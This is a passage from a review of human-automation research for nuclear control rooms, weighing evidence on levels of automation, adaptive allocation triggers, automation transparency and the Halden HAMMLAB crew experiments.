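"Failure" in the second row means the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. When people followed wrong advice, the analysis treated this as a sign of poor situation awareness rather than as a failure.

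The improvement in routine performance is the best supported of the four results. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. One of the two was Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which tested a wider range of levels than Endsley and Kiris had. In his talk *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021), Wickens himself called the effect on situation awareness weak though significant, and said that its correlation with failure performance did not prove causation.

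Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, takeover performance was tied for the two less automated aids and worse for the most automated one. That pattern gives a tau of −0.82, which looks strong, although they described the evidence as weak. The averages therefore show the direction in which performance tends to change, but a designer cannot use them to calculate how much worse a crew would do.

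### Where the cost begins

Onnasch's group also looked for a point at which failures start to harm performance much more, and suggested that it comes when automation moves from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that compared designs on both sides of that boundary, the average tau for performance after a failure was −0.90, compared with −0.34 for the whole set. The proposed explanation, which is close to that of Endsley and Kiris, is that people remember a situation better when they have chosen an action themselves.

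The boundary is plausible, but little evidence supports the figure of −0.90. The results for individual experiments imply that only two of the six measured performance after a complete failure, both by Manzey's group in Berlin. In the 2012 experiment, performance after the failure suffered only when the aid had also carried out the actions. Students who had received advice but acted on it themselves took over as well as those who had received only a diagnosis.

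Wickens describes an experiment with a simulated space robot arm that also supports the general idea. Participants steered the arm by hand, followed a guidance line, or let an autopilot follow the line. Everything worked for the first six trials. On the seventh, the coordinates were wrong, so the line led into a table, and the alarm for nearby hazards also failed. Performance with the autopilot was the best on the first six trials but the worst on the seventh. The guidance line also improved performance on the first six trials, and it reduced performance only slightly when it was wrong.

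O'Hara and Higgins present the boundary as "Point A" on a graph. They say the trade-off is acceptable up to this point, but that performance during automation failures drops sharply beyond it. The curve comes from the meta-analysis, where it was a hypothesis and not a line fitted to data. Onnasch's group concluded from the results that the benefits of automation came with some risk at every degree, including those below the boundary. Each increase in automation seemed to raise the risk somewhat, and the increase across the boundary seemed to raise it most.

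### When more automation is worth it

Whether a high degree of automation is worthwhile depends on how often it fails and how much a failure matters. Suppose a crew with high automation scores 96 in routine cases and 40 when the automation fails, while a crew with low automation scores 90 and 80. These scores are invented because the meta-analysis provides only rankings.

High automation gains 6 points in every routine case and loses 40 in every failure. If *p* is the fraction of cases in which the automation fails, high automation has the better average when:

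6 × (1 − *p*) > 40 × *p*

This is true when *p* is below 6/46, or about 13%. Automation that failed that often would be unacceptable in most plants, so high automation almost always performs better on a simple average.

But a simple average treats a point lost in a failure as no worse than a point lost on an ordinary day. In a nuclear plant, the first might mean damaged equipment and the second a slightly slower start-up. If a point lost in a failure counts a hundredfold, the condition becomes:

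6 × (1 − *p*) > 4,000 × *p*

Now *p* has to be below 6/4,006, or about 0.15% (roughly one case in 670). Automation that failed once in 1,000 cases would still be worth having, but not if it failed once in 500. It is also hard to confirm that a system meets this threshold, because engineers would need about 2,000 cases in a row without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.15%.

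In the same calculation, if the automation failed in 1% of cases and the hundredfold weight applied, high automation would be the better choice only if the crew's score after a failure rose from 40 to about 74. Lowering the degree of automation would help with failures but give up some of the benefit in routine operation. Adaptive allocation is meant to keep most of that benefit by using high automation only some of the time.

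A better display is another possible remedy. Wickens describes an experiment in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a series of correct recommendations, the aid directed one aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants had an additional display that showed the aircraft's heights from the side. They handled this first failure much better than the others, and their routine performance also improved slightly. However, the experiment did not include a failure of a less automated aid, so it does not show whether the display removed the whole disadvantage of high automation.

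### How far the results reach

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 pooled experiments and Air Force personnel new to the task in another. Only three experiments used experts, who were pilots, air traffic controllers or drone operators. The trade-off looked much the same whoever took part, but three experiments are too few to show that expertise makes no difference.

The experiment with pilots, by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in 2001, suggests that expertise does not fully protect people from being misled by an automated aid. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, one aid told pilots whether ice had formed on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended a response. Both aids improved pilots' decisions when the aids were right, but when the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the motion of the aircraft contradicted the advice. Their performance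 dropped more with the aid that recommended a response.

The tasks were also much simpler than running a reactor. The life-support simulator had nine possible malfunctions, and students learned to diagnose all of them in one 4.5-hour session. Reactor operators have years of training, written procedures and colleagues who may notice a mistake, but they also have to deal with many interacting systems. Jamieson and Skraaning, who later challenged the trade-off with data from Halden, argue that simple and complex systems are fundamentally different, so results from one are a poor guide to the other. Wickens and colleagues, in their reply, accept that the lack of real operators in complex settings was an obvious drawback of the meta-analysis.

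The trade-off could be larger or smaller for a licensed crew. None of the 18 experiments let participants practise handling an automation failure beforehand, and Manzey and colleagues cite earlier work on the life-support task in which people checked diagnoses more carefully if they had already seen the aid fail. Crews who practise such failures on a training simulator might therefore do better than the students. But the students came to trust an aid after 18 correct diagnoses in about two hours, while a controller in a power plant may work properly for years before it fails.

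## Laboratory experiments on adaptive allocation

The argument for adaptive allocation is that people do better when help comes and goes with the situation than when the same help is always there. Many experiments compare adaptive automation with manual work rather than with constant automation, so they don't test this claim. People usually do better with an aid than without one, so a good result in these experiments may have nothing to do with the adaptation.

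In a 2007 experiment by Wilson and Russell, summarised by O'Hara and Higgins, participants used four simulated drones to search for targets. When signals from the brain, heart and eyes suggested overload, the computer slowed the targets down and made messages about the drones easier to reach. Performance improved by 50%. But slower targets are easier for anyone, and no group had slower targets all the time, so the result doesn't show whether adapting the help to workload made a difference.

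### Choosing a control group

A control group with static automation has the same aid as the adaptive group, but at a fixed level. Comparing the two groups shows whether letting the allocation change has any benefit. However, the groups may receive different amounts of help, and that alone could explain the result.

A yoked control group rules out this explanation. The experimenters pair each control participant with someone in the adaptive group and give both the same help at the same moments. If the partner's workload turns the aid on from minute 4 to minute 7, the control participant also has it then, busy or not. Both get the same amount of help and the same number of switches, so if the adaptive group does reliably better, the reason is probably that the help was timed to their workload.

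A yoked control still can't replace a static one, because well-timed help may work better than badly timed help but worse than constant help. Most of the experiments below have only one of these controls, and several have neither.

### Noticing failures after a spell of manual work

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used controls with static allocation in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants in a flight simulation did a tracking task and managed the fuel while automation handled the engines. The automation occasionally failed, and participants had to detect the failures. The experiment had three 30-minute sessions.

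For the first 40 minutes, every group was poor at noticing failures. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for 10 minutes and then returned it to the automation. In another group, only the participants whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. The control groups left the task automated throughout. After the manual period, both adaptive groups noticed significantly more failures.

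O'Hara and Higgins put the improvement at about 66%. This is probably a relative figure, so detection could have risen, for example, from 30% of failures to 50%.

The experiment is good evidence that a short period of manual work can make people better monitors. It is weaker evidence for using measured performance to trigger that work, because the group that took over at a fixed time also improved. If the effect carries over to a power plant, scheduled manual periods could produce it without any system for measuring operators' performance. Parasuraman and colleagues followed the effect for only 40 minutes, whereas a control room shift lasts many hours. They also measured only whether people noticed failures, not how well people then found the cause and brought the process back under control.

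O'Hara and Higgins found no other direct test of whether adaptive allocation helps people manage automation failures, and they call the supporting evidence "quite limited". There are a few similar experiments, including a 2010 study by Shaw and colleagues in which students controlling three drones could choose how much to automate. When the automation couldn't handle an event, these students dealt with it about as quickly as students working manually.

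In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues also had participants watch for automation failures while a separate tracking task switched between manual and automatic control. The failures therefore occurred in a different task from the one whose automation adapted, whereas in the 1996 experiment participants took over the same task they had been supervising.

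### Help that depends on performance

Three experiments with simulated drones and ground robots compared static automation with adaptive automation triggered by the operator's performance, and the adaptive version gave better results in all three. In the earliest, by Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser in 2009, university students planned routes, answered messages and pressed the space bar when a target they had already identified moved on a map. A target-recognition aid was absent, always present, or present only when the student's detection of these movements fell below a set level.

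According to O'Hara and Higgins, students noticed the most changes with the adaptive aid and the fewest with no aid. The students rated their workload lowest with the adaptive aid and highest with no aid. Situation awareness was better with either form of the aid than without it, but the two forms did not differ significantly.

Le Blanc and Oxstrand (2014) of Idaho National Laboratory report instead, in *Initiators and Triggering Conditions for Adaptive Automation in Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, that situation awareness was better with the adaptive aid than with the static one. The disagreement would make sense if average situation awareness was higher with the adaptive aid but the difference was not statistically significant. If so, the experiment supports the claim that adaptive automation improved performance and workload compared with static automation, but not that it improved situation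 awareness.

In 2011, Calhoun, Ward and Ruff combined several measures of how well participants supervised drones into one score. The level of automation rose when the score fell below one threshold and dropped when the score passed another. Participants analysed images better with this adaptive automation than with static automation. Performance on their other main tasks followed a similar pattern, though the differences were not always significant. Participants also rated their workload as lower and their situation awareness as higher with adaptive automation.

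In a 2012 follow-up, participants again worked faster and more accurately with the adaptive version. This time, rated workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly between the versions, nor did trust, which was slightly higher for the static version. Calhoun's group later weighted the score by each task's importance and frequency. Performance did not change, but participants found the switches less disruptive.

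It is less clear why the adaptive versions did better. None of the accounts mentions a yoked control, so the triggers may have helped because they changed the allocation at the right moments or simply because they varied the work. All three adaptive versions also relied on a steady supply of responses to score, which operators don't produce when they are supervising.

### Help that depends on brain activity

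Brain signals don't have this limitation, and experiments with them provide the clearest evidence that timing matters. In one experiment, students did a tracking task, which meant continually correcting a drifting marker. The adaptive group got help at times determined by their electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from sensors on the scalp. A yoked group got help on the same schedule as the adaptive group, and a third group got it at random. The adaptive group tracked better than both and reported a lower workload.

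O'Hara and Higgins credit this experiment to Sebok and colleagues (2003), but it is more likely the work of Prinzel and colleagues, who published an experiment on the same kind of system that year. Le Blanc and Oxstrand cite the Prinzel paper and a 2004 paper by Freeman and colleagues for the finding that EEG-triggered automation outperforms a yoked control.

Systems of this kind often use an engagement index, which Taylor (2012), in *Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment*, sets out as:

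engagement = beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

Each term is the strength of brain activity in one frequency band: 14 to 26 cycles per second for beta, 8 to 13 for alpha and 4 to 7 for theta. Beta tends to rise when people become more alert, while alpha and theta can indicate a drop in attention. With invented readings of 12 for beta, 10 for alpha and 14 for theta, the index is 0.5. If beta rises to 18 while alpha falls to 8 and theta to 10, the index doubles to 1.0.

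Le Blanc and Oxstrand note that these systems worked best when they reduced the automation as engagement fell. This is encouraging for supervisory work, because an operator on a quiet shift is more likely to lack engagement than time. But tracking needs constant small corrections, so inattention causes errors within seconds, whereas the same lapse in a control room might not affect anything for an hour.

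Two other experiments suggest that the timing of help matters. In 1999, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn used a model to predict workload instead of measuring it with sensors. People did better when automation increased with predicted workload than when it increased in quiet periods or when they worked manually. In 2010, Ting and colleagues had graduate students supervise a simulated cabin air system, a task closer to process control. A combination of brain and heart signals determined how many variables, such as oxygen and temperature, the computer controlled. Students did better and felt less strain than when the automation responded to errors. Both versions changed with the situation, so the experiment compared two triggers, although O'Hara and Higgins call the error-triggered version non-adaptive.

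### Which part of the work to hand over

The benefit of adaptive allocation may depend more on which functions are transferred than on when. Kaber and Endsley tested both factors in 2003 with a demanding screen task. Students tracked and eliminated moving targets while watching a gauge. The experimenters set the level of automation to low, intermediate or high, and alternated periods of automation with manual work on a fixed schedule.

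Performance on the main task and situation awareness depended most on the level of automation. Performance was best at low levels and situation awareness at intermediate ones. The alternation mainly affected workload and how well students watched the gauge. O'Hara and Higgins point out that changing automation on a timetable, rather than in response to a trigger, may take help away just when someone needs it. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to changing automation, but not whether well-chosen changes would work better.

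In 2005, Kaber and colleagues tested automation that was triggered by workload. Students cleared simulated aircraft for landing, and a second task, monitoring a gauge, measured their workload. When they neglected the gauge, automation took over one part of the main task: acquiring information, analysing it, making decisions or carrying out actions. The automation helped more with acquiring information and carrying out actions than with analysis and decisions.

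Kaber's group measured performance while the automation was working, so this result does not necessarily contradict the research on fixed levels, where drawbacks appeared after failures and seemed to grow as automation moved towards choosing and carrying out actions. Both findings give some support to leaving decisions to people. Taylor offers another explanation, that acquiring information and carrying out actions may have been the most demanding parts of this particular task. If so, designers should find out which parts of a task burden operators most instead of always automating the same stages.

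Exposure to different levels of automation can also have a delayed benefit. In a 2003 study by Ryser, trainee operators ran a simulated chemical plant mainly by hand, mainly with high automation, or with a level that varied between trials. Those whose level varied ended up with the best understanding of what the automation did. The level never changed during a trial, so plants might achieve the same result through training.

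### What a change costs

Several experiments found that changes in allocation can themselves harm performance. In 2007, Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi had students play the video game *Tetris* with or without an aid that projected where the falling block would land. Switching the aid on or off disrupted play, apparently because it happened while players were mentally rotating a block. In the hardest version of the game, players did better when the aid came on than when it went off, and in the easiest version they did better when it went off. The switches followed a timetable, so they may have come at worse moments than they would have with a good trigger.

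A 2006 robot-control experiment by Kaber, Wright and Sheik-Nainar used a model of expected workload, and situation awareness also dropped immediately after each change in allocation. Le Blanc and Oxstrand report that situation awareness was best when control was manual throughout, followed by an adaptive version in which people did most of the work.

Cosenzo and colleagues found mixed results for adaptive automation in 2010. Students guided a simulated ground robot and looked for threats with no automation, static automation, or adaptive automation that depended on the number of targets on the display. When the load rose, threat detection suffered more with static than with adaptive automation, but adaptive automation was no better than manual work. When the load fell, threat detection was best with adaptive automation. The students' workload and their detection of changes on a map did not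 differ between static and adaptive automation.

A follow-up by Reinerman-Jones and colleagues in 2011 was less favourable. Higher levels of automation helped whether the load was high or low, but switching made performance worse when the load was high. O'Hara and Higgins attribute this to distraction when people were already busy. This is a serious problem for any system that adds automation in response to overload.

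Whether a change in allocation improves performance overall depends on how long the new configuration lasts. Suppose, using invented figures, that each switch lowers an operator's performance by 12 points for 20 seconds, and that the new configuration is otherwise 4 points better than the old one. Switching over and back loses 2 × 12 × 20 = 480 point-seconds. The new configuration gains 4 point-seconds every second, so it would have to last 120 seconds to make up the loss, and a shorter change would do more harm than good.

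### When help arrives late

According to O'Hara and Higgins, Taylor and colleagues showed in 2013 that adaptive help is better than static help when the adaptive help matches the demands of the task. Taylor's 2012 dissertation appears to describe the same experiment, but most of its results suggest the opposite.

Sixty students operated a simulated ground robot. They drove it along a route, watched its video for armed enemies and monitored a map on which icons appeared, disappeared or moved. Only the map task became harder in demanding periods, when the map changed about 10 times a minute instead of 4 and showed about 24 icons instead of 8. For 31 students, an automated aid supported this task by beeping whenever the map changed. For the other 29, the aid drove the robot, a task that did not become harder. Every student used the aid in both a static form, which was always on, and an adaptive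 form, which went on and off.

| Aid | Map changes noticed, static | Map changes noticed, adaptive | Correctly identified, static | Correctly identified, adaptive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beep | 85.9% | 70.0% | 59.7% | 50.3% |
| Self-driving | 56.0% | 54.0% | 43.3% | 40.8% |

The static form was clearly better on both measures with the beep, but with self-driving the difference was small, and significant only for correct identification. Threat detection improved slightly in the adaptive scenarios, from 0.922 to 0.938 on an index where 1 is perfect. The students also thought they had performed better in those scenarios, although they had missed more changes on the map. Favourable ratings of adaptive automation, like those Calhoun's group collected, therefore need support from an objective measure.

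The static form may have done better because of the timing. Demand rose or fell every six minutes, and the adaptive aid followed three minutes behind. Taylor chose this delay to represent the time a real system would need to recognise a change, and deliberately made it rather long. The aid was therefore off for the first half of each demanding period and on for the first half of the easier period that followed, so students were no more likely to have it when demand was high than when it was low.

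The scores fit this explanation. Students who never had the beep noticed 55% of changes on average, and students who always had it noticed 86%. The beep group, with the aid on half the time, scored almost exactly halfway between, at about 70%. The experiment is therefore a poor test of well-timed help, but it shows how a delay meant to prevent needless switching can cancel the benefit of adapting. The beep also had little downside for these students, at least on the map task, so a designer with such an aid might as well leave it on.

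### Who gives the command

In 2012, Kidwell and colleagues compared changes in automation level commanded by the operator with changes triggered by performance. Students supervised several unmanned vehicles, analysing images, finding targets and planning routes with low, medium or high automation. They performed better and felt more confident when they chose the level themselves, but their workload was higher. O'Hara and Higgins report the researchers' view that choosing the level keeps people involved and makes the system more predictable. The experiment had no static condition, so both versions could have been worse than a fixed level.

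Sauer, Nickel and Wastell used a simulated process control task, which is closer to running a reactor than controlling a group of drones is. They compared letting operators change the level of automation with three fixed levels. Le Blanc and Oxstrand report that performance was the worst of the four conditions when operators set the level, except during an automation failure, when it roughly equalled performance under operation by consent. Participants tended to choose low levels of automation, which limited the performance of the whole system. A plant operator might do the same to stay in practice or because they don't trust the automation, and it isn't obvious that a designer should overrule that choice in either case.

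A compromise is to let the computer suggest a change and the operator decide whether to accept it. Kaber and Riley tested this in 1999, using neglect of a secondary task as the sign of high workload. Participants did better when the changes were compulsory. Those who could refuse a suggestion also neglected the secondary task more, probably because weighing each suggestion took effort.

In 2013, Li and colleagues tested allocation that either the student or the computer could change. Students moved a simulated robot arm with help in avoiding collisions and following a path, and each form of help could either guide the student or take control. One group had a fixed allocation, a second commanded the changes, and a third had changes triggered by poor performance. A fourth group used a hybrid in which students could ask for changes and override those the computer made. The hybrid generally gave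 the best performance and the lowest workload, and students preferred it. They also preferred commanding changes themselves to having poor performance trigger them, because unexpected changes sometimes confused them.

This result supports the case for hybrids, but it comes from one experiment with students, and the hybrid condition offered more ways to get help than any other.

Recent work with professionals also favours consent, though on different measures. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (November 2025), tested 24 US Army aviators on simultaneous cockpit-like tasks. A model of their workload determined when automation was offered. Some handoffs were voluntary and others forced, and the display either did or did not explain what the automation was doing and why. The aviators understood the situation much better and relied on the automation more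 appropriately when handoffs were voluntary.

In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) reviewed aviation research and recommended automation transparency, meaning an interface that shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. In the trial a year later, the transparent display unexpectedly increased workload and reduced the aviators' understanding of what was happening and what would happen next. The extra information apparently took attention away from the tasks. Vogl and colleagues now suggest giving explanations selectively or on request. All four conditions were adaptive and the available account describes no static control, so the trial doesn't show whether adaptive automation is better than static automation.

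### Triggers for a small reactor

Le Blanc and Oxstrand asked which triggers would suit small modular reactors, where they expected operators to mostly monitor automation and step in when something unforeseen happened. They judged each trigger by the experimental evidence and by whether a control room could use it, but did not strictly rank them.

| Trigger | Experimental evidence | Use in a small reactor |
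|---|---|---|
| Operator command | Mixed, but promising when operators delegate whole tasks | Easy to build; designers would need to define the tasks |
| Critical event | Few studies; helped with severe, time-critical faults | Suitable when people have no time to respond |
| Operator performance | Inconsistent | Unlikely to work, because operators have few actions to measure |
| Brain or heart signals | Good for EEG measures of engagement | Not yet; the equipment is intrusive and needs calibration for each person |
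| Workload model | Better than manual work; not compared with other triggers | Needs no sensors, but cannot detect an operator's actual workload |

Delegation means the operator hands over a task at whatever scale is convenient. In a tube rupture, an operator might tell the computer to isolate the damaged steam generator, to close one group of valves, or to do nothing. In two experiments with drones, people did better when they could delegate the largest tasks, even in scenarios where they had to return to fully manual work.

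Le Blanc and Oxstrand considered delegation and EEG measures of engagement the only methods that consistently improved performance. The evidence for delegation is weaker than this suggests. One of the three supporting studies is the drone experiment by Shaw and colleagues, which O'Hara and Higgins criticise for comparing adaptive conditions only with manual work. Le Blanc and Oxstrand also acknowledge that nobody had yet shown that delegation works in a complex process control task.

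There is even less evidence on heart signals. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu compared a heart-rate trigger with a performance trigger, and handing the computer the whole task with handing it only part. In the published version that Le Blanc and Oxstrand cite, people did best when variation in heart rate triggered the changes and the computer took the whole task. But heart and brain signals vary from day to day in the same person, so even a system calibrated for each operator might need regular adjustment.

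### Where the reviews agree and disagree

O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive automation generally improves performance, with exceptions that the research cannot fully explain. They suspect that in some experiments the automation's help did not match what people found difficult. They found no consistent benefit for situation awareness, partly because many researchers did not specify whether they had measured awareness of the whole situation or of the automation.

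Their conclusion on workload is harder to accept. They expect adaptive automation to reduce workload compared with manual work but increase it compared with static automation. Yet in the experiments they describe that had a static control condition and found a difference in workload, workload was usually lower with adaptive automation. The expected increase is plausible when operators command the changes, because requesting them takes effort, but in most of those experiments the system triggered the changes.

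Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, reviewed 14 experimental papers, mostly on cars and aircraft, selected from about 14,000 search results. They found that the benefit of adaptive automation depended on the context. Some studies found better performance when the system triggered changes in automation than when the operator commanded them. Others found that people who gave the commands understood the situation better and trusted the automation more. One found that neither approach could maximise performance while preserving situation awareness.

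A meta-analysis by Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, found more favorable results. It pools 35 studies and expresses each benefit as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Approximate benefit (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and failure management | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
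| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a value of 0.35 means the average person with adaptive automation does better than about 64% of people without it. Johnson found the largest benefits for triggers based on the operator's state and the smallest for those based on performance.

These averages deserve little weight when choosing between static and adaptive allocation, because Johnson combined studies that used static automation as the control with studies that used manual work. An unknown part of each benefit may come from automation in general. The paper doesn't list the 35 studies, so readers can't separate the two groups. The safety figure also includes measures of situation awareness, so it adds little to the 1996 experiment's evidence on whether people cope better when automation fails.

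According to O'Hara and Higgins, most participants were students and the tasks were simplified, as in the experiments on fixed levels. The students usually worked alone, but a reactor crew can also adapt by moving tasks between members, for example when the supervisor asks the turbine operator to take over feedwater. Computer-triggered changes might support or interfere with this cooperation, and experiments with one person can't show which.

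The failures in these experiments were also relatively clear-cut. O'Hara and Higgins found no study of adaptive automation that gradually loses some of its function, though they think a gradual loss may be harder to detect than a complete failure. The feedwater controller that hides a deteriorating valve is a similar case. A system that changed the allocation only when the water level moved would probably react too late to help.

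## The HAMMLAB automation experiments from 1997 to 2009

At Halden, professional crews ran a whole simulated plant, so the results could show how much of the laboratory evidence carries over to a control room. The results are only indirect evidence about adaptive allocation, because none of the automation experiments that the Halden researchers have listed publicly varied the allocation with the operators' workload.

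That list comes from Jamieson and Skraaning's talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. Greg Jamieson is an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning works at IFE in Halden. In a later talk, *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (2024), Skraaning described the full-scope experiments as the first phase of a longer programme. They ran from 1997 to 2010 and concentrated on automation transparency and levels of automation. Some of the more striking conclusions come from researchers' later reanalysis of the data, which other people had collected for somewhat different purposes.

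| Year | Experiment | What the researchers varied or examined |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Trust in automation | Operators' trust in automatic systems |
| 1998 | Types of automation | Level of automation and complexity of the scenario |
| 2000 and 2001 | Human-centred automation | Information about the automation's activity, and type of malfunction |
| 2001 and 2002 | Procedure automation (two experiments) | How much of a procedure the computer carried out |
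| 2004 | Extended teamwork | Teamwork; the public list gives only the title |
| 2009 | Coping with automation | Transparency, staffing, overview displays and complexity of the scenario |
| 2009 | Out-of-the-loop performance | Signs that crews had lost track of a highly automated plant |

The two entries for 2009 seem to be parts of one large experiment. Blackett, Eitrheim and Bye (2022), in *The Challenge of Assessing Human Performance and Human Reliability for First-of-a-Kind Technologies*, count nine full-scope studies of how people and automation work together. That matches the list if the two 2009 entries count separately and a procedure experiment on a French simulator is included.

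Public information about these experiments is uneven because many of the original results are in Halden's own reports, which circulated mainly among the project's members. Open sources give little more than the titles of the trust and teamwork experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning's talk includes an unlabelled chart of how well people in four roles understood the process, with and without a handheld device. The roles appear to include a field operator, who works in the plant, and the device's effect depended on the role. The chart would fit a study of teamwork that extends beyond the control room, but linking it to the 2004 experiment is a guess.

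According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, Halden used the term "human-centred automation" for automation that supports operators in the role it leaves them. Their tasks must not exceed what a person can be expected to handle, and they must have enough information, controls and time to do those tasks well. A system that left a crew ten valves to close within a minute would not meet these requirements, however reliable it was. Halden was also developing FAME, a method and software tool for function allocation, and in 2002 it planned to evaluate FAME on scenarios from its human-centred automation experiments.

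### Scoring a crew's work

Crews that supervise automation take few actions that can be scored, so Halden needed another way to measure performance. Its main measure is the Operator Performance Assessment System (OPAS). Before the experiment, process experts work out what a competent crew should notice and do in each scenario, and they give more weight to the more important items. During the scenario, an expert records which items the crew completes. The score reflects how much of the expert solution the crew achieved.

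A much simplified version for a steam generator tube rupture might have four items:

| Item | Weight | Completed? |
|---|---:|---|
| Identify the damaged steam generator | 3 | Yes |
| Stop its feedwater | 3 | Yes |
| Close its main steam isolation valve | 3 | No |
| Check that its level has stopped responding to feedwater | 1 | Yes |

This crew earns 7 of 10 points, or 70%. The weights are invented for this example. The score suits realistic work because it gives credit for noticing things as well as for operating controls, and because experts can write a list for almost any scenario.

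The score also depends heavily on those experts. A crew that finds an unexpected but good solution may lose points unless the expert recognises it as equivalent. Scores are also hard to compare between levels of automation. If a computer stops the feedwater and closes the valve, those items no longer measure the crew, and the remaining items may be easier or harder than the ones the computer took over. The score is therefore most useful for comparing crews that have the same work to do, for instance with two different displays.

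Halden's measure of human-automation cooperation relies on operators' own judgement of how well they worked with the automation. Ann Britt Skjerve and Skraaning wrote about the quality of this cooperation in 2004. The rating can reveal problems that a performance score misses. For example, a crew might isolate the steam generator in time and still report that nobody understood why the automation had closed a valve. But operators can be wrong about how things went, as the students in Taylor's experiment were. A high rating suggests that operators had a good experience with the system, but it is evidence of safer operation only if OPAS scores or response times support it.

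### Showing operators what the automation is doing

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that "transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings. In human factors research, it means that operators can see into the automation. In fields such as computer networking, it means that a system works so smoothly that its users forget it is there. Skraaning and colleagues suggest "apparency" for the human factors meaning. The distinction matters a great deal for adaptive allocation, because a system that changed the division of work invisibly would be transparent in the networking sense and could easily cause mode confusion.

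Skjerve and two colleagues described two of the Halden experiments in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (2002). Operators handled two types of automation malfunction with two types of interface, one of which gave explicit information about what the automation was doing. These are presumably the human-centred automation experiments of 2000 and 2001. They appear to be the first two of the three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson analysed in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019).

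Licensed crews took part in all three, on full-scope simulators. In the first two, the displays showed the activity of five kinds of device that work on individual parts of the plant:

- **Interlocks** prevent an action when it would be unsafe.
- **Controllers** regulate quantities such as power, temperature and pressure.
- **Limitations** keep the plant within set operating values.
- **Protections** keep it from exceeding set safety values.
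- **Programs** switch a group of components on or off in a fixed order.

Without such a display, an operator whose pump fails to start may not know whether it is broken or blocked by an interlock, and each calls for a different response. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that making these devices visible appeared to improve human performance. Because the original experiments included automation malfunctions, this is some of the programme's most useful evidence for designers. It suggests that hiding automation causes at least part of the trouble with it, and that a plant can reduce that trouble without changing how tasks are divided between operators and automation.

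In the third experiment, the automation carried out procedures and so controlled the plant more broadly, and separate displays represented it as an agent, almost like another crew member. Skraaning and Jamieson found no comparable benefit from transparency and warned against assuming that the principle extends to this kind of automation.

The result may differ because an interlock has only one simple thing to display, while an agent that runs a procedure has goals, a current step and a next step. Operators may have had to turn from the plant displays to the agent displays to follow it. The third experiment also appears to be the 2009 one, in which the researchers varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity as well. These differences from the earlier experiments make it hard to tell whether the type of automation explains the result.

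Research on computer agents outside nuclear power is similarly mixed. In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments on a US military model of how much an agent should reveal about its actions, reasoning and expected results. Performance improved as the model predicted in some experiments but not in others, and effects on workload were mostly weak. Some experiments found clear gains in trust. One experiment found small improvements in situation awareness, which the model is named after, and another found none. The displays differed so much between experiments that a poor result could come from the model or from how the display implemented it.

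An adaptive system would probably be more like the agent in the third experiment than like an interlock, because the tasks it had to report on would keep changing. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning raise two practical questions about such agents from their own design work. They ask whether the crew should deal with many small automatic systems or a single one that represents them all, and whether one operator should talk to the automation or the exchange should be open to the whole crew. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels of automation. With adaptive allocation, the second choice determines who knows that a task has moved between the crew and the computer. If the computer notifies only the turbine operator, the supervisor may assign work based on an outdated allocation.

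### Ranking six scenarios by level of automation

The 1998 experiment on types of automation used NORS, a simulator based on the Loviisa plant in Finland, and was partly funded by a French nuclear safety institute. Its designers made the unusual assumption that the level of automation and the work are so closely linked in real life that separating them gives artificial results. A laboratory researcher can hold a task constant and change only the aid, but in a power plant, events that trigger a lot of automation usually differ in kind from those that leave the work to the crew.

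They therefore did not switch automation on and off within a scenario. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed six realistic scenarios and classified them by level of automation. The plan was to cover high and low automation in both simple and complex scenarios by choosing suitable events and adjusting them to fit.

This made the scenarios believable but the results hard to interpret. If crews did worse in the highly automated scenarios, the cause might be the automation or harder faults in those scenarios. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that the two effects were deliberately mixed in the design, and their reanalysis of the performance data gave ambiguous results.

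They then used the simulator data to check whether the three experts might have misclassified the scenarios. For each scenario, the data included the number of automatic devices involved, the total time those devices were active, and figures for manual replacements, where operators did the work by hand. From these they built several indexes of the level of automation. One added up the activity of controllers, protections and programs and subtracted the manual replacements. Another did the same with durations, and others combined counts with durations, left out the manual work or treated each kind of device separately.

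None of the indexes reproduced the experts' classification. The indexes also classified the scenarios so differently from one another that Jamieson and Skraaning could justify almost any classification by choosing a suitable index. The following invented figures for three scenarios show how this could happen.

| Scenario | Automatic actions | Manual replacements | Minutes of automatic activity | Minutes of manual work |
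|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 12 | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 60 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 14 | 30 | 10 |

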